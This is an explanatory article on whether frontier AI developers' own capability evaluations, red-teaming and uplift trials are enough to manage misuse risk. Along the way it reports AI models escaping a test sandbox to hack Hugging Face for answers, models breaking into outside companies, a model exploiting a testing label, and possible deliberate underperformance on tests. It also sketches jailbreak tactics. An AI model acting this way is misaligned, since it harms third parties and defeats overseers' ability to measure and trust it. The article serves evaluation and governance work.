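# Whether developer-run safety research and misuse testing of frontier AI models is sufficient

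## What developers test for, and what "sufficient" could mean

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Frontier developers are the companies that train them, the best known being OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These developers test their own models for dangerous abilities, design safeguards against misuse, try to break those safeguards and decide whether to release the models. Researchers, legislators and the developers themselves disagree about whether this is sufficient.

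Misuse means harm that a person deliberately causes with a model's help. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes harm that people cause with stolen models as well as released ones. A model can also cause harm that no user wanted. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) describes a case that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which models being tested escaped their isolated environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the test. A criminal could use the same hacking skills, so OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) treats malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model as two routes to the same severe harm, each with its own safeguards.

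Developers concentrate on a few kinds of misuse. One is help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* puts biological tests first because biological threats could do the most harm, and notes that a nuclear weapon takes classified knowledge and fissile material. Another is cyberattack, where a model might let an unskilled attacker do what once took an expert, or let an expert attack many more targets. A third is manipulation, which covers influence operations and election interference. OpenAI and Google both call their work on manipulation exploratory, and OpenAI expects monitoring after release to help more than testing beforehand. Developers treat fraud less formally. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra mentions it among other harmful requests, separately from the assessment of catastrophic abilities.

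A safety framework is a developer's published policy for handling the most serious risks. It links levels of dangerous capability to the safeguards and decisions they call for. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with such a policy. All twelve describe safeguards for released models. Nine define capability thresholds, and nine state conditions for halting a release. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are both safety frameworks, and they follow much the same reasoning.

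### From threat model to monitoring

In a hypothetical case, someone with an undergraduate degree in biology tries to produce a known, dangerous virus, keeps failing, and asks a chatbot what is going wrong.

The developer should have considered this person long before the request arrives, as part of a threat model. This is an explicit account of who might cause a harm, by what steps, and where a model could help. Here, the person is a novice with some training, the steps run from obtaining the virus to releasing it, and the model could help by troubleshooting in place of an experienced colleague. Google says its staff start by identifying the main foreseeable routes to severe harm, then define the minimal set of capabilities a model would need for them.

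Developers next run a dangerous capability evaluation, which tests whether the model can perform tasks of this sort. Testers might give it laboratory problems and compare its answers with those of specialists. Refusals would obscure what the model can do, so developers often test a helpful-only version, which answers harmful requests too. They also try to bring out the model's full ability (called elicitation), for example by giving it tools or more computing time. OpenAI treats the result of any one such effort as a lower bound, since users may later find ways to get more out of the same model. The relevant measure for the threat model is uplift, which is how much more likely the person is to succeed with the model than with other resources, such as a search engine.

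The developer then compares the evidence with a threshold, the level of capability at which its framework requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's threshold for this case is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats. Google also sets alert thresholds, meant to give warning before a model reaches the dangerous level. If a model stays below every threshold, Google deems its risk acceptable and the process ends. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having reached a threshold because it could not rule that out.

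Over the line, the safeguards have to do the work. Anthropic (2026), on the web page for its policy, keeps a description from October 2024 of four planned layers, and the invented request shows what each is for:

- Access controls decide who gets which version. A vetted laboratory might receive looser restrictions, while the person in the example would not.
- Classifiers, smaller AI models that scan text, read the request and the answer as the model writes it, and can cut the answer off.
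- Slower and more thorough classifiers look at the exchange again afterwards.
- A response team looks for new jailbreaks (methods of getting round the safeguards) and patches them.

Developers also train the model itself to refuse harmful requests. And they have to protect its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because someone who steals them can remove the refusals and run the model without the filters.

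Before release, the developer attacks its own safeguards. Red-teamers, people or programs that try to make a system fail, might present the virus question as vaccine research or spread it over several conversations. They look mainly for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across a whole class of harmful requests. The developer uses these tests and the threat model to estimate residual risk, the risk that remains with the safeguards in place.

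Somebody must then decide whether that remainder is acceptable. Google gives the decision to an internal governance body, which may weigh how well the safeguards work, how widely the company will offer the model, how often people have attempted such misuse before, and whether a rival's model with weaker safeguards is already available. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the final decision to the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer.

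The person in the example can type the question only at this stage. If the safeguards work, the model refuses or a filter stops the answer, and the company may close the account. If they fail, monitoring may still detect the exchange. Google says it may revise its safeguards and its estimate of residual risk based on what it learns from monitoring.

OpenAI went through these steps, some of them overlapping, when it assessed Astra's cyberattack capabilities in the summer of 2026. Its highest threshold, "Critical", covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Astra scored 100% on a public test of writing attack code for known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed ones, and Astra far outperformed its predecessor there too. In expert-led tests, Astra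 broke out of a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI at first judged only that Astra might reach the threshold. It gathered more evidence over several weeks, and delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened and tested the safeguards. On 1 September, it reported that Astra met the threshold and that it considered the safeguards adequate. It released the model on 3 September, after announcing that only a small group of testers would initially have the advanced cybersecurity functions. Outside red-teamers took part in the testing, but OpenAI set the threshold, decided that Astra had crossed it, and judged the remaining risk low enough.

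### Why developers do this work themselves

Part of the reason is that only the developer has the model before release, and outsiders can test it only if the developer lets them in. Some tests also need a great deal of computing power. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives the example of gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. To find out whether an attacker could retrain the model into a dangerous one, OpenAI tried to do so itself. It judged that the infrastructure and expertise for this were "not commonly available outside of major AI labs", and asked outside assessors to review its methods and results instead of repeating the experiment.

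Staffing is less clear-cut. Freedman, who heads the policy organisation Fathom, and Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, want independent bodies to verify developers' safety work. They grant that most expertise in frontier safety is in the companies, but name several outside organisations that they think already have much of what is needed. They conclude that what is missing is a system that requires and pays for independent evaluation. On that view, the present arrangement helps keep expertise in the companies as much as it is justified by the expertise already there.

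The first commitments were voluntary. OpenAI (2023) dates its voluntary commitments to July 2023, and in the same year METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of a safety framework. Anthropic published the first version of its policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write frameworks, and four more joined later. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act then used the frameworks as a foundation, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a breach can cost up to $1 million, though what counts as a breach remains unclear. The California law thus holds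 a company to a document that the company wrote, and Anthropic still describes its policy as a "voluntary framework".

### Four questions inside "sufficient"

A developer may do well at one point in the chain and fail at another, so it helps to ask four questions separately.

The validity of these tests depends on whether they measure the real risk. A model might correctly explain why a virus culture failed but be little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. It might also do poorly on a written test but still help a user who keeps asking. OpenAI concedes that some of its tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that a high score does not establish that it has. Google says that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis" because the science is young.

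Even a perfect measurement of a model's ability does not show whether its safeguards are effective enough at reducing risk. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for its predecessor. This large improvement does not by itself show how likely a determined attacker is to succeed, because that depends on all the safeguards together and on how often the attacker tries. An attacker can rephrase a refused request and try again, while filters and account bans may stop attempts that the model would have answered.

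Credibility here means that outsiders can check what a developer claims. Freedman and Hadfield argue that the public has no independent way to tell a company with excellent safety practices from one with mediocre practices. They cite the incidents of summer 2026 as evidence. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, which no one had noticed at the time. The public learned of this because Anthropic chose to report it, which is to the company's credit but also shows how much the public depends on developers being candid.

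The last question, consequence, is whether bad results change what the company does. A developer could run valid tests, publish everything and release the model anyway. The Astra delay is evidence that worrying findings can change a schedule, although the Hugging Face incident, rather than a test of Astra, prompted part of the delay. The written commitments are looser. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development. The frameworks can also change. In August 2026, while Astra was still awaiting release, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework.

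### How much risk is acceptable

Judging whether testing is sufficient requires a standard, which engineers in older industries usually base on the probability and severity of a harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. These thresholds describe what a model can do, but not how likely a catastrophe becomes once it can do it.

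Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the organisation SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks against practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% for defining its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it will accept. They argue that a company that doesn't state its tolerance still sets one implicitly through its choice of safeguards, where outsiders cannot easily examine it. A stated tolerance would also show when the company later lowers its standard. The scores cover the companies' written commitments as of 2025, which may differ from what the companies do, and several developers have since issued new versions of their frameworks. OpenAI's newer governance framework defines severe harm to include more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, but it doesn't specify what probability of such an incident would be too high.

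The thresholds also use different baselines. OpenAI measures the help a model gives a novice against the tools available in 2021, and Google measures against a world without generative AI. For novel biological weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing against a world with only the best models of 2023. The later the baseline, the less uplift a new model will appear to give. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out that "meaningful uplift" identifies the right concern but lacks the numbers needed for consistent enforcement.

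*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes expected harm as a common measure for misuse. The method divides a danger into scenarios and estimates the expected harm from each with and without AI. If scenario *i* would do harm *sᵢ*, and a model raises its yearly probability from *pᵢ* to *qᵢ*, the model adds (*qᵢ* − *pᵢ*) × *sᵢ* of expected harm a year through that scenario, and its total is the sum over all scenarios. As an invented example, suppose an attack that would kill 100,000 people has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, and a model doubles that chance. The model then adds ten expected deaths a year, which a developer or regulator could compare with a limit set in advance. Setting the limit would still be a moral and political choice, but the choice would be visible to everyone.

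For biological weapons, the paper found too little evidence to support a numerical limit. Probability estimates are missing for how many people would try to make them, how far they would get alone, and how much further they would get with a model.

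## Measuring what a model can do for an attacker

Nobody can observe in advance how much further an attacker would get with a new model, so developers test the model on parts of an attacker's work. They publish the results in a system card, the report that accompanies a model's release. OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.5 (spring 2026) and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) are detailed enough for a reader to follow a dangerous capability evaluation from the choice of tasks to the verdict. By September, OpenAI had retired several of the tests it had used in the spring.

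### Choosing the tasks

In OpenAI's threat model for biological weapons, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it could help a novice produce a known threat, and the "Critical" threshold if it could help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous one.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rests on the hypothesis that a lack of laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for novices. This skill includes troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, which practitioners learn at the bench and rarely write down. OpenAI tests models on both with four sets of questions. The first contains 322 virology questions from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Each describes a laboratory scenario and lists four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. In ProtocolQA, the model has to explain how to fix serious errors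 that the question writers put into published laboratory procedures. A third set, made with the company Gryphon Scientific, covers knowledge that an outsider could normally get only by finding the people who did the work. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists with doctorates wrote down procedures that they had used and that are not available online, then added mistakes.

A model's help to an expert is harder to test, since asking a model to design a pathogen would itself be dangerous, so OpenAI uses stand-in tasks. In one, the model predicts how well three bat coronaviruses enter cells that carry a receptor protein from various mammals. Academic researchers had measured the answers using versions of the viruses that could not reproduce. They had not published the results, so the model could not have memorised them. In another task, the model predicts how a virus that infects bacteria will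 mutate over 30 days. OpenAI acknowledges that these tasks are further from a real threat than the design work they represent. A poor score is therefore only indirect evidence about whether a model could help design a weapon.

Hacking is easier to test directly, because testers can build a network and let the model attack it. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a vulnerable program to retrieve hidden text. It also used CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications, and 15 cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the attacker has to chain several steps together, such as stealing a password on one machine and using it to enter another. In the most open-ended test, VulnLMP, the model spent days searching widely used software for flaws that nobody had planted.

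### Getting past refusals

Safety training can make a model look less capable than it is. Astra scored 63% on the Gryphon questions, well below OpenAI's threshold of 80%, but it had refused to answer many of them. When OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%, above the threshold.

Counting refusals as successes gives a cautious upper estimate, since the model would surely have got some of those questions wrong. SecureBio, which tested Astra separately, leaves out refused questions. This is misleading unless those questions are about as hard as the rest. OpenAI uses a helpful-only version of the model for the Critical tests, where refusals are most likely. That version did slightly better than the ordinary Astra on the coronavirus task (0.45 against 0.42) but worse on a task about protein function (0.35 against 0.40), so testers who want the highest score have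 to run both.

Anthropic's newest models illustrate the difference between ability and willingness. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Anyone who defeated Fable's safeguards would have the abilities of Mythos, so the evaluation has to measure those abilities.

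### Why a low score proves little

Completing a task proves that a model can do it, but failing is weaker evidence that it can't, because an attacker might succeed with better instructions, better tools or more time than the testers gave it. A low score is therefore reassuring only if the testers made a serious effort at elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can.

For some tasks that effort is considerable. In a test of predicting how well the shells of modified viruses assemble, OpenAI gave Astra 5,000 worked examples, a programming environment and web search. In VulnLMP, the software around GPT-5.5 ran many lines of investigation at once, and a separate checker confirmed whether a crash was a real security flaw. OpenAI still calls its results a lower bound.

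In its August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI also described running capability tests at maximum reasoning effort to get "an upper bound". This is compatible with calling test results a lower bound if the upper bound refers to the settings OpenAI offers its users, and the lower bound to everything anyone might get out of the model. Readers would be falsely reassured if they assumed the upper bound covered determined attackers.

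Better elicitation might make a model more persistent. GPT-5.5 passed more cyber ranges than its predecessor, GPT-5.4, and OpenAI attributed the gain to GPT-5.5's persistence in exploiting flaws. GPT-5.4 might therefore have passed more ranges if the software around it had pushed it to keep trying.

How much elicitation is enough depends on who the attacker is. An ordinary user can rewrite a request and connect the model to tools, but a thief who has the weights can also retrain it. Anthropic experimented with reducing some of Claude Opus 4.7's hacking abilities during training, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) later gave the model a set of expert-level hacking tasks. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, Opus 4.7 succeeded 48.6% of the time, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview,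 a more capable model that Anthropic had kept restricted. On CyberGym, a benchmark in which models reproduce known software flaws, Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% and Mythos Preview scored 83.1%. These gaps are useful evidence about what a customer could do with Opus 4.7, but much weaker evidence about what a thief could do, because a thief might be able to train the missing skills back in.

### Retraining gpt-oss for the worst case

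Anyone can download an open-weight model and modify it, as a thief could with stolen weights, so OpenAI itself tried to make gpt-oss dangerous before releasing it in 2025. Its researchers trained the model to stop refusing requests and then made two specialised versions, one trained on biology tasks with access to a web browser and the other on capture-the-flag challenges. They ran dangerous capability evaluations on both and compared the scores with those of OpenAI's closed models and other companies' open-weight models.

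Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a model OpenAI had rated below High for both biology and cybersecurity. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss offered at most a small gain in biology. OpenAI concluded that releasing it would not substantially advance what people could already do with open models, and published the weights in August 2025.

This is far better evidence than an ordinary low score, because the people trying to make the model dangerous had the skill and computing power to do it well. But the comparison with o3 is only as reliable as OpenAI's rating of o3. The comparison with other open models measures only the risk that one release adds, and if every developer reasons this way, many small additions could add up to a large one. The study also compared models' test scores, not what people managed to do with the models' help. Finally, OpenAI cannot recall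 the weights if someone later finds a better way to train them.

Outside reviewers, including SecureBio and METR, examined a draft of the study and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11 of them, and its changes included adding a test of laboratory troubleshooting that the model could not have seen in training. The reviewers did not repeat the training, so the main result still depends on how hard OpenAI's own team tried.

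### One success in sixteen

The same model may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. Its score therefore depends on how many attempts it gets. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. To estimate it, testers make *n* attempts, count the *c* successes, and calculate how often a random selection of *k* attempts would include at least one of them:

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

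Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the share of selections that contain only failures.

If a model succeeds once in 16 runs, a developer could truthfully report a success rate of either 6.25% or 75%. The model's pass@1 is 1/16, or 6.25%. For pass@12, there are 1,820 ways to choose 12 of the 16 runs, and 455 of them leave out the successful run, so the result is 1 − 455/1,820, or 75%.

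Sixteen attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. One success in 16 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 0.2% and 30% per attempt. Sixteen failures don't prove that a model can't do the task, since a model that succeeds one time in ten would fail all 16 attempts almost a fifth of the time.

Pass@12 is the better measure for an attacker who can easily try again and can tell when an attempt has worked, such as someone looking for a flaw in a program on their own computer. Pass@1 is better for an intruder in a monitored network, where one failed attempt may alert the defenders. It is also better for a novice in a laboratory. If a model gives twelve different answers and one is right, a novice who can't tell which one may have to spend weeks testing them.

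OpenAI scored GPT-5.5 differently on different tests. For capture-the-flag challenges, it reported pass@12 from 16 runs. For CVE-Bench, it used pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, reasoning that a consistent model costs less to use and is more likely to evade systems that look for repeated attacks. It counted a cyber range as passed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 tries. GPT-5.5 passed 14 of the 15 ranges, and GPT-5.4 passed 11. The range GPT-5.5 failed required forging a security certificate and redirecting network traffic to steal a key.

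The 93% does not mean that 93% of attacks would succeed. When Irregular, a security company, tested GPT-5.5 for OpenAI, the model solved 7 of Irregular's 11 long attack scenarios at least once, but its average success rate was 26%. Irregular also found that each success with GPT-5.4 had cost 2.7 times as much, so an attacker with a fixed budget could afford more tries with GPT-5.5.

AISI's results show the same gap. GPT-5.5 succeeded on expert-level hacking tasks 66.7% of the time with one attempt and 90.5% with five. It also completed one of AISI's cyber ranges, a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimated would take an expert 20 hours. OpenAI's card reports one success in ten attempts on this range, whereas AISI's published results, according to Digital Watch, report two. With so few attempts, one extra success doubles the apparent rate.

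Grading errors can also distort scores. OpenAI found that the public grading program for SEC-bench Pro, which tests a model's ability to find flaws in browser software, could not reliably determine whether a model had found the intended flaw. This artificially limited how high models could score. OpenAI had another AI agent check the reasoning behind each result and reported the improvement to the benchmark's maintainer.

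### Comparing the model with experts

A score of 48% on a laboratory test means little without human scores for comparison. OpenAI based its thresholds on the scores of specialists who answered the same questions, either in its own tests or in tests run by others. The table gives Astra's results on the four tests for the High level.

| Test | Questions | Astra's score | With refusals counted as correct | Threshold based on experts |
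|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA | 108 | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Gryphon tacit knowledge | 60 | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds when refusals were counted as correct, and OpenAI rated it High as a precaution. Surprisingly, it missed the experts' mark on ProtocolQA, which uses well-known published procedures, but beat it on TroubleshootingBench, which uses obscure procedures and is harder for experts. A general claim that the model is "better than experts" at laboratory troubleshooting would therefore be too strong.

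The expert groups are small. The virology comparison comes from 36 specialists, who averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set the threshold near the 80th percentile, so about four in five of them scored lower. ProtocolQA had 19 scientists and TroubleshootingBench only 12, so two or three strong performers largely determine the TroubleshootingBench threshold. The Gryphon threshold is tougher because it uses the experts' most common answer to each question, which removes many individual mistakes.

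OpenAI hasn't always described these comparisons the same way. In GPT-5.5's card, it called the 54% on ProtocolQA a consensus score, but in Astra's card it called the same number the 80th percentile. It also compared GPT-5.5's virology score with the 22.1% average instead of the higher 31%. Neither difference changes a verdict, but both make it harder to compare results across models.

Experts are a natural comparison because the novice in the threat model lacks an experienced colleague, and a model that answers as well as an expert might take that colleague's place. Only trials with people can test whether a novice could use the model's answers.

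OpenAI had no such scores for the Critical level, so it surveyed 14 outside experts about where to set the thresholds and combined their views with internal discussion. It set the threshold for the coronavirus task at 0.75, and Astra scored 0.42. Astra also fell short of the thresholds on the other three tests. OpenAI calls these thresholds preliminary and admits that setting them is difficult.

OpenAI had already changed two earlier thresholds. One was for a test that asked models to pick out which of five designed proteins would bind to a target. OpenAI used a threshold of 50% for GPT-5.5, but the Astra card lists the past threshold as 30%. The other was for a test of designing DNA sequences, where the threshold rose from winning 80% of comparisons with a simple free program to winning 90%. The models scored so far below the thresholds that the changes made no practical difference, but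 the change to the protein test would have decided the result for a model that scored 40%.

### When models outgrow the tests

A test is saturated when models do so well on it that it can no longer measure improvement. OpenAI's capture-the-flag challenges were saturated by the time of GPT-5.5, so OpenAI did not run them on the more powerful GPT-5.5 Pro. By September it had retired them, along with CVE-Bench. Among the biology tests in the table, OpenAI suspects that the Gryphon set is saturated and that TroubleshootingBench is getting close, although Astra's scores on them were not near 100%. A test can be saturated below 100% because flawed or disputed questions can keep even an excellent model from a perfect score.

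Scores on question sets can level off while a model's other abilities keep improving, so an evaluation made up only of questions can miss progress. On two of SecureBio's knowledge tests, Astra did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But when SecureBio asked the models to reproduce biological AI systems from published papers, the helpful-only version of Astra reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for Sol. Astra was also the first model SecureBio tested that could produce usable protein designs within the limits of the task.

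A replacement test can have problems of its own. One of the replacements, the public test ExploitBench, measures how far a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. A model gets partial credit for intermediate steps, and full credit if any of five attempts lets it run its own code. Astra scored 100% at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried, so the test was already saturated. As feared, memory had also helped. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one from a later year, and used that instead. OpenAI's version with newer flaws gave stronger evidence of skill than the perfect score, because Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had known about.

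The protein-binding test failed for another reason. Exactly one of the five proteins in each question was a true binder, and OpenAI did not tell the models this. Some intermediate versions of Astra inferred it from a label that testers had left in the computer environment. With that information, a model can guess correctly a fifth of the time without using any biology. Astra itself scored zero, but OpenAI still retired the test.

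Government testers have also had difficulty keeping their tests ahead of the models. The range that GPT-5.5 completed once or twice in ten attempts had no active defences. AISI then built a much harder one called Zero Energy. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the designers reviewed the network's security and did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 before an unrelated technical fault stopped its last run. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI had expected the range to last "for a lot longer".

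Zero Energy showed a clear difference between Sol and Astra, but it cannot distinguish Astra from a more capable model. It also does not show how the models would do against a company whose security staff were actively trying to stop them.

### From measurement to "cannot rule out"

Once a model has passed every test for a threshold, those tests can't show how far beyond it the model is. If the tests for the next threshold are new or indirect, failing them is weak evidence of safety. The decision then depends on how experts interpret incomplete evidence and on whether the company, when unsure, treats the model as having crossed the next threshold.

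Before saturation, a company could sometimes point to a specific failure. In VulnLMP, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 large amounts of computing power to attack well-protected software. The model found promising flaws but never produced a complete working attack. OpenAI saw that it was poor at judging which flaws deserved more work, and used this as evidence that the model was below Critical. OpenAI could not make that argument for Astra. In August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* gave the first verdict, based on expert assessments as well as internal tests, that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level.

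Anthropic had used the same reasoning a year earlier. According to its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company could not rule out that the model crossed its threshold for help with weapons, so it released the model with the stricter safeguards known as ASL-3. This is a sensible default when tests are imprecise, because needless safeguards mostly inconvenience users, whereas missing ones could contribute to many deaths.

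Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, covers helping people with basic technical training make known weapons. The next threshold, CB-2, covers replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones. In its card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help attackers with ample resources. Anthropic also placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, with some uncertainty.

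These judgements may well be right. CB-2 is a demanding standard, and Anthropic kept strong biological safeguards on the public version. Still, if a company treats doubt as enough to cross one threshold but not the next, the amount of doubt matters a great deal, and Anthropic does not quantify it. The tests may also not have kept up with the models. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the decision on Mythos 5.1, found that Anthropic had introduced its newest automated test for CB-2 in May 2026, with an earlier and less capable model, though Anthropic also relied on evaluations by people. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), the company also changed the threshold for new weapons, which complicates comparison with earlier verdicts.

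In its newest card, for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI left the biology rating at High and the cyber rating at Critical. It also rated the model High for AI self-improvement, a first for a model it had released to the public. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes that scores fell slightly on the biology tests for the High level and rose a little overall on those for the Critical level. He doubts that the model is Critical in biology but isn't confident, partly because a model that recognises a test might deliberately underperform. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) offers some independent support for the biology rating. SecureBio also tested a version without biological safeguards and found mixed changes across its benchmarks but no sudden jump in ability.

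In its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI now separates the tests that decide a rating from exploratory tests, which it runs for information. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several of the exploratory tests. In Bio-Probe, the model estimates whether an experiment will support a hypothesis, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. EUREKA-Bench scores the model's new methods in computational biology separately for accuracy and novelty. Another test measures how much of a simulated laboratory project the model can carry out alone, using harmless organisms. These tasks are closer to research than the older question sets and should take longer to saturate. But it is harder to say what score would be dangerous, because there is no obvious human score to compare with and no agreed path from a good hypothesis to a weapon.

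OpenAI noted that studies of people working in real laboratories might eventually change even its High rating for GPT-6 Astra.

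## Trials with people: does the model help a novice do harm?

A novice in a laboratory needs practical skill as well as correct answers. Someone growing cells, for example, has to keep them free of contamination and judge by eye whether they are healthy. Written tests barely measure this tacit knowledge, even when the questions are about troubleshooting. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by the research group Epoch AI, suggests that developers' tests may therefore miss the physical obstacles that make sceptics doubt AI could help anyone build a biological weapon.

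Specialists disagree about how large those obstacles are. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports that the experts it surveyed generally thought tacit knowledge was important, though some thought it might be overstated as a barrier. Anthropic was unsure how uplift in a test translates into real-world uplift. The most direct way to find out is an uplift trial, which compares people who have the model with people who don't.

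### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the person in the threat model, such as students with little laboratory experience. They randomly assign each person to a group that can use the model or to a control group that has only the internet. Random assignment matters because people who chose to use the model might also be more skilled or more determined. Ideally, the researchers provide a helpful-only version of the model.

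Both groups then attempt the same harmless stand-in for the dangerous task, such as producing a virus that doesn't cause disease. Scorers should not know which group produced each result, so that their expectations can't affect the scores.

If a share *p₀* of the control group succeeds and a share *p₁* of the group with the model does, the absolute uplift is *p₁* − *p₀* and the relative uplift is *p₁*/*p₀*. Estimating expected harm requires the absolute uplift, because a large relative uplift can mean few additional successes. A rise from 1% to 2% doubles the success rate but adds only one success per hundred attempts, while a rise from 40% to 60% multiplies the rate by only 1.5 but adds twenty.

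### How many people a trial needs

Chance alone will usually make one group do better than the other. Researchers therefore choose a significance level, often 5%, which is how often they would find a difference if the model had no effect. They also choose the power, which is the probability of detecting a real effect of a given size. For 80% power at the 5% level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

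*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p₀*(1 − *p₀*) + *p₁*(1 − *p₁*)] / (*p₁* − *p₀*)²

Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% therefore takes 196 people in each group (7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01), or about 400 in total. They all need supervision, equipment and weeks of free time.

A trial with 15 people in each group would have only about a 4% chance of detecting the same doubling, so it couldn't rule out a moderate effect. It would have about a 90% chance of detecting a much larger effect, such as a jump from 10% to 70%.

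Researchers running small trials can learn more from each participant by giving a detailed score instead of a pass or fail. But it is then hard to say what a better score means for an attacker.

### Anthropic's trials on paper

In Anthropic's earlier trials, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring biological weapons, using either basic internet resources or the internet and a version of Claude without safeguards. Anthropic argued that Claude should be compared with the most easily accessible alternative, which it took to be the internet. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, compared seven companies in *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). For one of Anthropic's planning trials, it lists groups of eight to ten people, with the consulting firm Deloitte grading the plans. It lists no trials for the other six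 companies.

In later trials, biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders scored the protocols on a 96-point scale and checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 critical failures notable.

The ten people using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, the ten using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, and the twelve using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Anthropic reports that the groups using Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview did significantly better than people with only the internet. But the control group for those two models had just six people, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

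Oddly, Opus 4.6 appears less helpful than Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, and with ten people in each group, a difference of one failure could easily be chance. Such comparisons could mislead a developer that relied on them to track progress between models.

In another trial, Anthropic asked 20 molecular biologists with doctorates to design novel biological workflows. It said in advance that it would look for a significant difference and for at least some participants who fully succeeded. Participants with a model scored about twice as high as those without, and Opus 4.6 helped no more than Opus 4.5. Experts did not broadly agree that any plan was highly creative or likely to work, so Anthropic concluded that the model did not yet provide the creative leap needed for novel threats. That conclusion is reasonable for a threshold about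 new weapons, but a model that doubles experts' scores still gives them substantial help.

Anthropic also gave ten biologists access to Mythos Preview and asked them to plan a biological catastrophe. It describes no control group for this exercise and relied on graders to judge how much the model had contributed. The graders found no plan that was both greatly helped by the model and likely to succeed.

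All these participants were already familiar with biology, and none had to carry out what they wrote. Anthropic stresses that even experts would find a perfect protocol hard to execute.

### Eight weeks in a real laboratory

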